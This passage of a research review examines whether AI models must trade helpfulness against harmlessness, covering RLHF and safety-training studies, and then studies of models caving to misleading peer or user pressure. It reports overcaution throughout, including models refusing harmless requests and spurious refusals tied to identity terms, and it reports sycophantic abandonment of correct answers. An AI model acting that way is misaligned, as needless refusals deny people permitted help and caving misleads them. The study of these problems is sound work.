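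Google mainly publishes changes from one model to the next. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports better safety than Gemini 3.0 Pro and few unjustified refusals, with a change of 0.10% on its automated test of text safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* records a rise of 1.17 points on a measure where lower is better, again with few unjustified refusals. Such small changes suggest that the models behave much like their predecessors, but without the starting levels, an outsider can't tell how safe they are or how often they refuse harmless requests.

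One recent Anthropic model followed the old pattern, but a later one may not have. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. A month later Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as combining high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests with some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. If the two rates are as good as described, Opus 5 is well off the OR-Bench line, although on longer conversations it only matched Opus 4.8.

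Claude Fable 5 shows why the model and the product need separate measurements. Anthropic found that the model itself very rarely refused harmless requests in areas such as its usage policy and users' wellbeing, but it also found some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic also put classifiers in front of the model that send some requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. It tuned them conservatively and said that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

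*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, far above that average, and that the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, saw them on about 35% of tasks. By September, Anthropic had reduced false alarms for Fable 5.1 to below Fable 5's level at launch. They were still more likely than with Opus 5 because Anthropic had deliberately kept a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills.

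## What happens to helpfulness and harmlessness when training is changed?

Training experiments avoid most of the confounders in comparisons of released models, but their results conflict. Some changes to the training recipe have improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, while others have improved one and worsened the other.

### Two sets of preferences

The debate goes back to Anthropic's early work on chat assistants. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid workers to talk to a language model and compare two replies at each step. In some conversations the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Reversing this second set of choices shows which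 reply was less harmful.

Bai and colleagues then trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all harmlessness comparisons to all helpfulness comparisons. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would pick the less harmful reply half the time, but the model trained only on helpfulness mostly picked the more harmful one, presumably because that reply did more of what the user had asked.

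Reward models trained on a mixture could learn both preferences, and larger ones did so more easily. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues minimised

loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss

and raised λ from 1 to 10. This lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, and can then apply a different standard to each.

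Their work on detecting harmful prompts supports this explanation. They built detectors from the internal activity of models of different sizes, using only ten examples of harmful prompts. The detector based on the largest model gave a random harmful prompt a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the smallest. If the scores for harmful and ordinary prompts follow bell curves of equal spread, this probability is Φ(d/√2), so discrimination d was about 2.2 for the largest model and 1.5 for the smallest.

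When Bai and colleagues trained assistants against these reward models, the early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive. They might tell a user who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues blamed this largely on how they had collected the data. A bare refusal earns a very high harmlessness score and is easy to learn. Because the workers always picked the worse reply, the data also contained almost no examples of a good response to a harmful request, such as explaining the harm and talking the person out of it. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

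The finished assistant was much less harmful than one trained for helpfulness alone, and still very helpful. On prompts written by professional writers, workers preferred its answers to the writers' own 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the helpfulness-only assistant. These prompts were easy, and the result did not quite fit the other rankings in the study, so it is only weak evidence that harmlessness training did not reduce helpfulness on ordinary requests.

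### What the "harmless" replies contained

Anthropic released these comparisons, and they became a standard dataset. Two years later, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* examined what was in them. The auditors read 4,200 of the replies that workers had preferred as less harmful, a tenth of the total, and sorted them into three groups:

- Acceptable (11.8%): the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
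- Unhelpful (44.5%): the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it.
- Harmful (43.7%): the reply was bad, but the alternative was worse.

A reward model trained on these choices learns to reward confused replies to harmful requests, while it learns from the helpfulness comparisons that confused replies are bad. The two halves of the dataset therefore conflict more than the two aims require, because a clear, reasoned refusal would be at least as harmless as a confused reply.

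The auditors also chose three older models that had not had extensive safety training and trained them on the data. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. They tested the trained models on XSTest, which combines harmful prompts with harmless ones that contain alarming words. Models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons refused almost nothing. The table gives the refusal rates after training on the full dataset and on a version that excluded prompts mentioning any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The last column applies the threshold model.

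| Model | Training data | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 61% | 34% | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 49% | 23% | 0.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 44% | 16% | 0.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 39% | 17% | 0.7 |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 63% | 26% | 1.0 |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 59% | 21% | 1.0 |

These models learned from the data to refuse, but they learned little about telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and some of what they did learn was spurious. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness half of the data than in the helpfulness half. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of harmless questions that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Filtering the data lowered the refusal rate for almost every group. Such refusals make a model less helpful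 without making it safer, so they are a defect of the data rather than a necessary result of making a model harmless.

The auditors then surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite Bai and colleagues' study. Half described the trade-off, or a loss of general ability from alignment training, as a consequence of making models safer rather than a possible result of crude objectives or poor data. Bai and colleagues had presented the trade-off as a limitation of their dataset, but in these papers it had become an assumption about safety in general.

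The audit doesn't show how much of the trade-off good data would remove. The auditors never trained a model on a repaired dataset, and they didn't intend the filtered version as a repair. They also labelled the replies themselves, and labelled each one only once.

UltraFeedback, another dataset, has a related problem. It originally scored each answer on four qualities, none of which was safety, but many developers use a version that only labels answers "chosen" or "rejected". *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 of its pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a safety scorer agreed 45.2% of the time, slightly less than chance. A developer who trains on these labels is making a choice between helpfulness and safety, perhaps without knowing it.

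### Separate labels and an adjustable penalty

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked workers to judge each pair of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Workers also marked each reply as safe or unsafe. From these judgements they trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C, which gives harmful replies a positive cost. The language model then had to

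maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ τ

where τ is the limit on harm. In practice they turned the limit into a penalty:

loss = −(average R) + λ · (average C − τ)

Here λ changes during training. While the average cost is above the limit, λ grows and training concentrates on reducing harm. Once the cost is below the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more again.

Three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, an early assistant built on Meta's LLaMA, reduced the share of harmful replies to the study's test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%. Based on human judges' preferences, the model's Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer the new model to Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

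Alpaca was a weak starting point, however, and a model far inside the Pareto frontier can improve on both measures without showing anything about where the frontier lies. Dai and colleagues provide a more informative comparison between the model with the adjustable penalty and seven models trained on R − νC, each with a different fixed weight ν from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights favoured one aim to the detriment of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still rated the model with the adjustable penalty higher, so the fixed-weight models had not reached the limit for this base model.

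It is less clear that the adjustable penalty caused the change. If λ settles at some value, the finished model minimises the same loss as a model trained with ν fixed at that value. A perfect training run with the right fixed weight should therefore do just as well. The advantage must come from the path training took, or from a good weight between the seven tested.

The separate labels are a more substantial change, because they keep information that is lost in a single label. Workers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on a single overall verdict. Training on the overall verdicts improved helpfulness markedly and harmlessness much less. *BeaverTails* (2023), whose labelling method Dai and colleagues followed, found no significant correlation in its dataset between a reply's helpfulness score and whether workers had marked it safe. This also gives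 some reason to doubt that the two aims are opposed.

A limit on average cost can still allow a few dangerous replies if many very safe ones offset them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors, including one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

Other researchers have changed the training step itself. Each aim has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves it fastest. Suppose that a model has two parameters, that the gradient for helpfulness is (4, 0), and that the gradient for harmlessness is (−1, 1). With equal weights, the combined step is (1.5, 0.5). Its effect on each aim is the product with that aim's gradient:

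helpfulness: 1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = +6

harmlessness: 1.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = −1

The step makes the model less harmless, although a step of (1, 2) would have improved both aims, by 4 and 1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, correct the weighted step towards directions that improve both. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods on safety training for Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Eventually no small step improves both aims, and their method stops. They prove that any such stopping point is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. A language model's loss has many stationary points, some better than others, so the method can find a better compromise without changing the weighted loss.

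### Judging the reply instead of the request

OpenAI made a larger change for GPT-5. It had trained its earlier models to classify each request and then either comply or refuse, which works badly when the same information has both innocent and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a request for the electrical details of igniting a firework from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem and refused outright when slightly different wording sounded more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same facts.

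Safe-completion training first shows the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model scores the reply's helpfulness h and another its safety s, both from 0 to 1. The final reward is

r = h · s

Help can be direct, meaning that the reply does what the user asked, or indirect, such as a reasoned refusal with useful alternatives. With invented scores, a risky request might produce these rewards:

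| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Explanation with some borderline details | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Because the scores are multiplied rather than combined in a weighted sum, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a clear violation. A bare refusal also scores low, so training encourages the model to find safe ways to help. Some compromise remains, as the last row shows, because a mild violation can still raise the overall score if it makes the reply helpful enough. How often this happens depends on the scale the safety model uses to score borderline replies.

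Yuan and colleagues compared two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. The architecture, the amount of safety training and all other data were the same. On about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects, an automatic grader found the safe-completion model safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe when the intent was plainly benign or malicious. Its safe replies were slightly more helpful on benign and unclear prompts, and more than a point more helpful on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4. The safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

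Independent reviewers then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5:

| | Refusal-trained | Safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Comparing o3 with GPT-5 can't isolate the effect of the training method, because GPT-5 was also more capable and trained on different data. In the matched pair, which does isolate that effect, the new method made replies more helpful and no less safe. The balance between helpfulness and safety seen with refusal training was therefore a result of that method.

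On the automatic helpfulness scale, a hard refusal scores 1, a reply that explains the risks scores 2, and one that offers concrete alternatives can score 3. The large gain on malicious prompts comes from replacing curt refusals with more useful ones, so it doesn't test the usual trade-off, which is whether a safe model must also refuse innocent requests. The gain on benign prompts is relevant to that trade-off, and it was statistically significant but small.

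The automatic grader also measured helpfulness only in replies it had judged safe. If a refusal-trained model answers one risky question in full and refuses another, the grader excludes the full answer as unsafe and counts only the refusal towards the model's helpfulness average. This makes refusal-trained models look less helpful than they were. The human comparison avoids the problem because reviewers chose between the two replies to every prompt, whether or not the replies were safe.

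OpenAI had also relaxed its rules on illicit behaviour, so some answers that would have counted as unsafe under the old rules, such as a general overview of car thieves' methods, now count as safe. The reviewers applied their own standards and still found the new model at least as safe, which suggests that the rule change doesn't account for the whole improvement.

### Agents that stayed on one line

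The strongest recent evidence of a trade-off in training comes from agents. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without specifying the new dose. A safe agent looks for the new dose or asks for it instead of guessing.

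Plaut collected attempts at every task from 27 models and had two other models grade each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut used these scores to choose the preferred and rejected examples for DPO, then trained four downloadable models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, on safety, on helpfulness, on one and then the other, and on the average of the two. Each trained model was tested on 72 tasks it had not seen and scored by the grader whose scores had not been used to train it.

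To measure how much of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training, Plaut used

persistence = (S₁ − S₀) / (S₂ − S₀)

where S₀ is the safety score after helpfulness training alone, S₁ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training, and S₂ the score after safety training alone. The average was 0.84, so 84% of the gain survived. The same calculation for helpfulness gave only about 0.1 or less, because later safety training wiped out nearly all of the earlier gain. In either order, the models ended up fairly safe and not very helpful. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was simply weak.

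Across all the trained models, the changes in safety and helpfulness lay close to a downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77, a correlation of about −0.88). Training for both at once produced another point on the line. Plaut started from the same models each time and changed only the training, so this is much better evidence of a trade-off than a slope across companies' models. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because safety training produced one cluster of models and helpfulness training another, much like Felsenstein's two groups of species.

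The line did not come from the examples. Among the attempts in the training data, safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01), and some models did well on both:

| Model, before Plaut's training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25 | 1.39 |
| Phi 4 | 2.69 | 1.74 |
| GPT-5 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.60 | 2.51 |

GPT-5.1 was more helpful than Llama 3.1 8B and far safer, so the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness is not fundamental at that level of performance. It is unclear why the smaller models did not learn to behave like GPT-5.1 when they had its attempts to learn from.

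Plaut suggests that there may have been too few examples for the combined training, and the rule for choosing them makes this explanation more convincing. Each attempt's safety and helpfulness scores were averaged, and a pair of attempts entered the combined data only if their averages differed by at least 2. The highest possible average is 3, so the rejected attempt had to average 1 or less. An attempt with full marks on either measure averages at least 1.5, so it could never be the rejected one. This excluded both complete refusals, which typically score 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and reckless successes, which score 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, from serving as rejected examples.

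The combined data therefore included no comparisons in which careful success was preferred to refusal or to reckless success. It mostly trained the model to avoid attempts that were both unhelpful and unsafe. A new training run that included the missing comparisons would directly test whether the line reflects the agents or the choice of examples.

### Conflict inside reward models

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* looked for the conflict inside the networks. Its 54 reward models came from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families and had at most 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers identified the neurons that were most active on helpful or harmless examples and switched them off.

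Switching off the "harmlessness" neurons in a harmlessness-trained model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Switching off the "helpfulness" neurons in a helpfulness-trained model lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7 points and raised harmlessness accuracy by about 5. The researchers concluded that neurons serving one aim often suppress the other.

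Simple damage to the model could produce much of the same pattern. A broken reward model chooses at random between two replies and scores 50%. The helpfulness-trained model preferred the correct refusal of a dangerous request only 0.2% of the time, so almost any damage would raise that score, and it rose to 14%. Its accuracy on harmless prompts that sound alarming fell from 91% to 70%. Both scores moved towards 50%, as one would expect if the model had merely become less decisive.

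Another experiment gives better evidence of conflict. About half of the important neurons were the same for both aims, compared with 30% expected by chance. The researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from each specialised model into a model trained on both aims. On harmlessness tests, the activity copied from the two specialised models tended to shift that model's results in opposite directions, while activity copied from random neurons tended to shift them in the same direction. On helpfulness tests, the effect was close to zero. The two aims therefore seem to compete for some of the same neurons, at least in judgements about safety.

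The cost of that competition depended on size in one family but not the other. This table compares the average accuracy of the two specialists with that of the model trained on both, using held-out examples from the training dataset:

| Reward model | Specialists | Trained on both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
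| GPT-2 small | 69.7% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.6% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

The SmolLM2 results agree with what Bai and colleagues found in 2022. The GPT-2 results don't, although the large GPT-2 models trained on both aims varied a lot between runs. All 54 models were also trained on the dataset that the 2024 audit had criticised, so some of the conflict between the two aims may come from labels that reward confusion in one half of the data and punish it in the other. Repeating the experiment with cleaner comparisons would show how much of the conflict comes from the labels.

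### Why the experiments disagree

In the chat experiments, a model is unsafe if it gives a user something harmful, whereas in ToolEmu the user usually wants something legitimate and the agent is unsafe if it acts without checking. An agent that stops to offer the user clear options typically gets 3 for safety but only 2 for helpfulness, while one that guesses can get full marks for helpfulness. The scoring therefore guarantees a small trade-off when only the user can supply the missing fact, but an agent that can find the fact with its tools can get full marks on both.

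They also define helpfulness differently. OpenAI gives credit for a safe alternative, whereas Plaut removed every mention of safety from the helpfulness instructions and asked how far the agent had carried out the request. Under Plaut's definition, much of OpenAI's gain on malicious prompts would disappear, but the gain on benign prompts would probably remain.

Model size also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from those of other factors. The clearest conflicts appeared in small reward models and in agents of up to 14 billion parameters, while OpenAI's success came with much more capable models. Results from Bai and colleagues and from SmolLM2 suggest that larger models lose less by learning helpfulness and harmlessness from the same data. GPT-5's advantage over the smaller agents could come from its size, its data or its safety training, and nobody outside OpenAI can vary these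 one at a time.

The effect of a new training recipe depends mostly on whether it gives the model information it lacked. Changing the weight on harmlessness moves the model's threshold for refusing but doesn't make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness can improve that ability, as can a larger model that is able to use them. Safe-completion training adds a response between full compliance and refusal, and a reward from which the model can learn when to use it. Plaut's combined training was meant to add such information, but the rule for selecting pairs excluded the most useful comparisons.

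On this evidence, the conflict in Plaut's agents and in the small reward models is real for the training methods that produced it. None of the experiments supports a fundamental trade-off, because each covers only a few training methods, but they also don't rule one out for some requests. In OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, GPT-5 answers the firework question by withholding the figures and suggesting manuals, safety standards and a licensed technician. That is safer than o3's full answer if the user is building a bomb, but less useful if the user is a licensed technician. As with the student and the poisoner who ask about the same toxin, GPT-5 can't be both fully useful to one user and fully safe with the other when it has only the text to go on.

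## Must a model that resists bad pressure also reject good corrections?

When someone tells a model that its answer is wrong, the model has only the text to judge by, and a person who is right may use the same words as a person who is mistaken. Developers want a model that keeps its correct answers and gives up its wrong ones. Several researchers have concluded that models that are better at keeping correct answers are worse at giving up wrong ones.

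### Resistance and receptivity

Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer under misleading pressure. Receptivity is how often it gives up a wrong answer when someone offers the correct one. To measure both, researchers first ask the model each question without pressure, then argue against its right answers and correct its wrong ones.

Either rate is easy to raise on its own. A program that never changed its answers would have a resistance of 100% and a receptivity of 0%, and a program that always gave in would have the reverse. Now suppose that a model keeps a fraction p of its answers and has no idea which of them are correct. Then

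resistance = p and receptivity = 1 − p

so the two add up to 100% whatever p is. This model faces a perfect trade-off, in which each point of resistance costs one point of receptivity. A sum above 100% suggests that a model can, to some extent, tell good corrections from bad ones.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist misleading arguments. Its resistance on safety questions rose from 6% to 99%, but its receptivity to good corrections fell from 72% to 1%. A test of sycophancy alone would have shown a near-perfect result, even though the model now behaved almost exactly like a program that never changes its answers.

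### A trade-off among nine models

Tan and colleagues' test, DuET-PD, draws on 1,300 academic questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and 946 safety questions. After the model's first answer, a user argues against it for three turns. The user either repeats another answer or adds one of six kinds of appeal, such as evidence, logic or an expert's endorsement. These are the results for the academic questions after the third turn:

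| Model | Correct at first | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 49% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 29% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 14% | 95% |
| Qwen2-7B | 40% | 32% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 10% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 3% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 5% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 32% | 17% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 24% | 27% | 88% |

GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine models, accepted 85.32% of valid corrections, while Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.74%. Tan and colleagues inferred a "capability-adaptability trade-off" from cases like these and suggest that capable models rely too heavily on their stored knowledge.

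The other models give little support for this. Qwen2-7B was much less accurate than GPT-4o and still accepted slightly fewer corrections. The rank correlation between initial accuracy and receptivity is −0.20 on the academic questions and +0.20 on the safety questions, and with nine models, chance could easily produce either. Llama-3.1-8B's openness is also less impressive than it looks, because it accepted 96.65% of the false corrections too. GPT-4o rejected more good corrections than Llama-3.1-8B but was much better at judging which ones to accept. Its rates of accepting good corrections and rejecting false ones add up to 134%, compared with 102% for Llama-3.1-8B.

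Another weakness of the comparison, shared by most studies of this kind, is that each model receives corrections only on its own mistakes. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than Llama-3.1-8B, and probably on harder questions, which may partly explain why it was less receptive to correction.

Resistance and receptivity are strongly negatively related across the panel, with a rank correlation of −0.88 on the academic questions and −0.70 on the safety questions. Even so, GPT-4o did better than Qwen2-7B on both rates, and GPT-4o-mini did better than Gemma-2-9B and both Mistral models on both.

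The two rates may be so closely linked because a model that can't check the evidence for a correction has little reason to treat valid and false corrections differently. For the two OpenAI models, adding evidence to a bare assertion raised acceptance of valid corrections by 7.70 points and of false ones by 8.72. GPT-4o-mini, one of those two models, wrote most of the arguments for both sides.

### Persuading and being persuaded

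A related claim is that models that persuade well are easy to persuade. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis, Roy (2025) had nine small open models play invented people and argue with one another about propaganda statements, and measured how far each argument shifted the listener's beliefs. Mistral-Nemo was the most persuasive model and the second easiest to persuade, and Phi-3-mini was the third most persuasive and the easiest to persuade. Roy called this pattern a "fundamental trade-off" between rhetorical creativity and stable beliefs.

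The thesis's ranking shows little sign of a trade-off between persuading and resisting persuasion. Llama-3.1-8B came second as a persuader and third in resisting persuasion, while Qwen1.5-7B was the worst persuader and among the easier models to persuade. The rank correlation between persuading and resisting is −0.22, but it rises to +0.43 without Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini. Roy's measure counts any shift in belief, whether or not it brings the listener closer to the truth, so it can't distinguish a model that resists only false claims from one that also resists correct ones.

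Larger models are clearer exceptions to the pattern. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were about equally persuasive, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation. GPT-4o was also more flexible about subjective claims, which have no correct answer. It was the second most persuasive of the seven models in the study and among the hardest to mislead, which is enough to show that one model can be both.

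In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim (2026) had eight newer models play a game in which one model tries to talk another out of an imaginary $100. Over 280 games, the rank correlation between skill at extracting money and skill at keeping it was +0.33. Eight models are too few to establish a positive relation, but there is no sign of an inverse one. Models that asked for proof, such as the fundraiser's credentials, tended to keep more of their money, while those that flatly refused tended to keep slightly less.

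Persuasiveness may also not be a consistent enough quality to trade off with anything. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine persuasion tests, and seven different models came first on at least one. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The rankings from the eight reliable tests had an average correlation of only 0.25, so a slope between persuasiveness and any other ability will depend heavily on which test is used.

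### Twenty-three models and four scripted peers

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, August 2026) reports a stronger test of whether resistance trades off against receptivity. The researchers measured both rates in 23 open-weight models from 19 families, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question alone, then saw it again with scripted answers attributed to four other AI assistants. All four gave the same wrong answer if the model had been right, and the correct answer if it had been wrong.

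They used three sets of questions: MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions without answer options. With no attempt to make the models more independent, the averages were:

| Questions | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA | 17.8% | 94.3% |

When the models abandoned a correct answer, 84% to 89% of the time they switched to the one their peers had named, so they were following their peers. Deferring isn't always a fault. On SimpleQA the models got only 9.4% of the questions right alone, and a model that is nearly always wrong has good reason to defer to four others that agree.

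Hussain and Nielbo then tried five ways of reducing conformity, four from earlier research and one of their own. In all five the model had to answer at once:

- Devil's Advocate: one of the four peers disagrees with the others, but gives an answer that is also wrong.
- Question Distillation: the model must focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers.
- Empowered Persona: the system prompt describes the model as a confident, independent expert.
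- Reflection: the model must reconsider the question on its merits.
- Anchored Reconsideration: the model may change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the others are right.

In each cell below, the first number is the change in resistance and the second is the change in receptivity, in percentage points.

| Method | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5, −3.7 | −0.7, −3.7 | +0.1, −1.0 |
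| Question Distillation | +5.1, −5.8 | +3.9, −5.4 | +1.8, −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5, −9.5 | +8.0, −10.8 | +5.4, −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9, −15.3 | +8.3, −16.0 | +10.0, −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9, −10.7 | +4.6, −11.2 | +5.1, −5.6 |

Every method lowered receptivity on every set of questions. When Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance and receptivity for the five methods and the untreated baseline, the six points lay close to a downward-sloping line, with an R² of 0.88 on MMLU, 0.80 on GPQA and 0.90 on SimpleQA. On MMLU, each additional point of resistance came with about two fewer points of receptivity.

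Six averages are not many, but the slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 individual models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two sets, so differences between models can't explain it.

Hussain and Nielbo fitted the line they call a frontier to every quick-answer method they tried, so it isn't a Pareto frontier and could have sloped upwards. The methods also aren't equally good, since on MMLU Question Distillation did slightly better on both rates than Empowered Persona and Anchored Reconsideration.

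The failure of Anchored Reconsideration is the most informative result because Hussain and Nielbo wrote that instruction to improve both rates. They tell the model to judge each answer on its merits but give it nothing new to judge by. A confident peer who is wrong looks the same to the model as one who is right, so an instruction to trust peers less applies to both.

The models kept more of their correct answers when a single peer also gave the correct answer. With one correct dissenter among the four peers, the share of correct answers that the models gave up for the peers' answer fell from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA. Disagreement alone didn't have this effect. Devil's Advocate, whose dissenter was also wrong, lowered resistance on MMLU in 14 of the 23 models.

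The larger panel also provides a second test of whether more capable models are more stubborn. On MMLU, more accurate models had higher resistance (r = +0.67) and somewhat lower receptivity (r = −0.42). The correlation with receptivity is barely significant, weakens to −0.32 on GPQA and disappears on SimpleQA. Model size made no detectable difference to conformity. These results only weakly support Tan and colleagues' claim, and again each model received corrections only on its own mistakes.

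### Reasoning before answering

In Hussain and Nielbo's sixth method, the models saw the same peers but were asked to work through the question step by step before answering, using up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Across all of MMLU, resistance rose by 2.6 points and receptivity by 2.2, but neither change was significant. On GPQA and SimpleQA, the method raised resistance and lowered receptivity, as the other methods did.

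The MMLU average mixes two kinds of question. In 20 subjects, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, a model can usually work out the answer. In the other 37, such as history and law, it mostly has to remember the answer.

| Subjects | Way of answering | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer can be derived | At once | 70.7% | 62.9% |
| Answer can be derived | After reasoning | 77.9% | 72.5% |
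| Answer must be recalled | At once | 76.3% | 57.9% |
| Answer must be recalled | After reasoning | 77.1% | 56.7% |

On the derivable subjects, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the threshold model, it raised discrimination from about 0.9 to 1.4, while the five quick methods mostly moved the threshold. On the recall subjects it did neither. Hussain and Nielbo attribute this difference to derivation, which gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. That explanation also fits the GPQA result, where many answers can be derived but these models, at 36.9% accuracy, rarely derived them.

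The finding needs confirmation because Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the pattern across the three datasets. Someone who knew only their written criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, and the difference appeared separately in each half of the subjects. But both checks reuse the same models and questions. The interval for the gain in receptivity is also wide, from +0.4 to +19.2 points.

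Some of the gain may also come from reasoning rather than from accepting corrections. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, so they missed some questions they could have solved with a little thought. The experiment had no condition in which a model reasoned without peers, so it can't show how many answers the peers helped fix. This matters for a claim about openness to correction, though hardly for a user who only wants the right answer.

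A better-worded prompt can occasionally improve both rates too. When Tan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to accept correct information and avoid being swayed by incorrect information, its resistance on safety questions rose from 6% to 19% and its receptivity from 72% to 87%. On the academic questions, the same prompt changed neither rate by more than two points. A likely reason is that the model could often recognise a safe answer when prompted to look for one, but prompting couldn't supply academic knowledge it lacked.

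### Room to reply

In *Room to Reconsider* (November 2026), Lee found that the apparent tension depends partly on how much a model may write before its final answer. Lee tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the model could reply up to a set length before making its final choice.

Lee reports a cave rate, the share of correct answers that the model gave up for wrong ones. It equals 100% minus resistance. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that the model replaced with right ones. It differs slightly from receptivity because the user never names the right answer, so the model has to find it alone. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

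| Model and questions | Longest reply, in tokens | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
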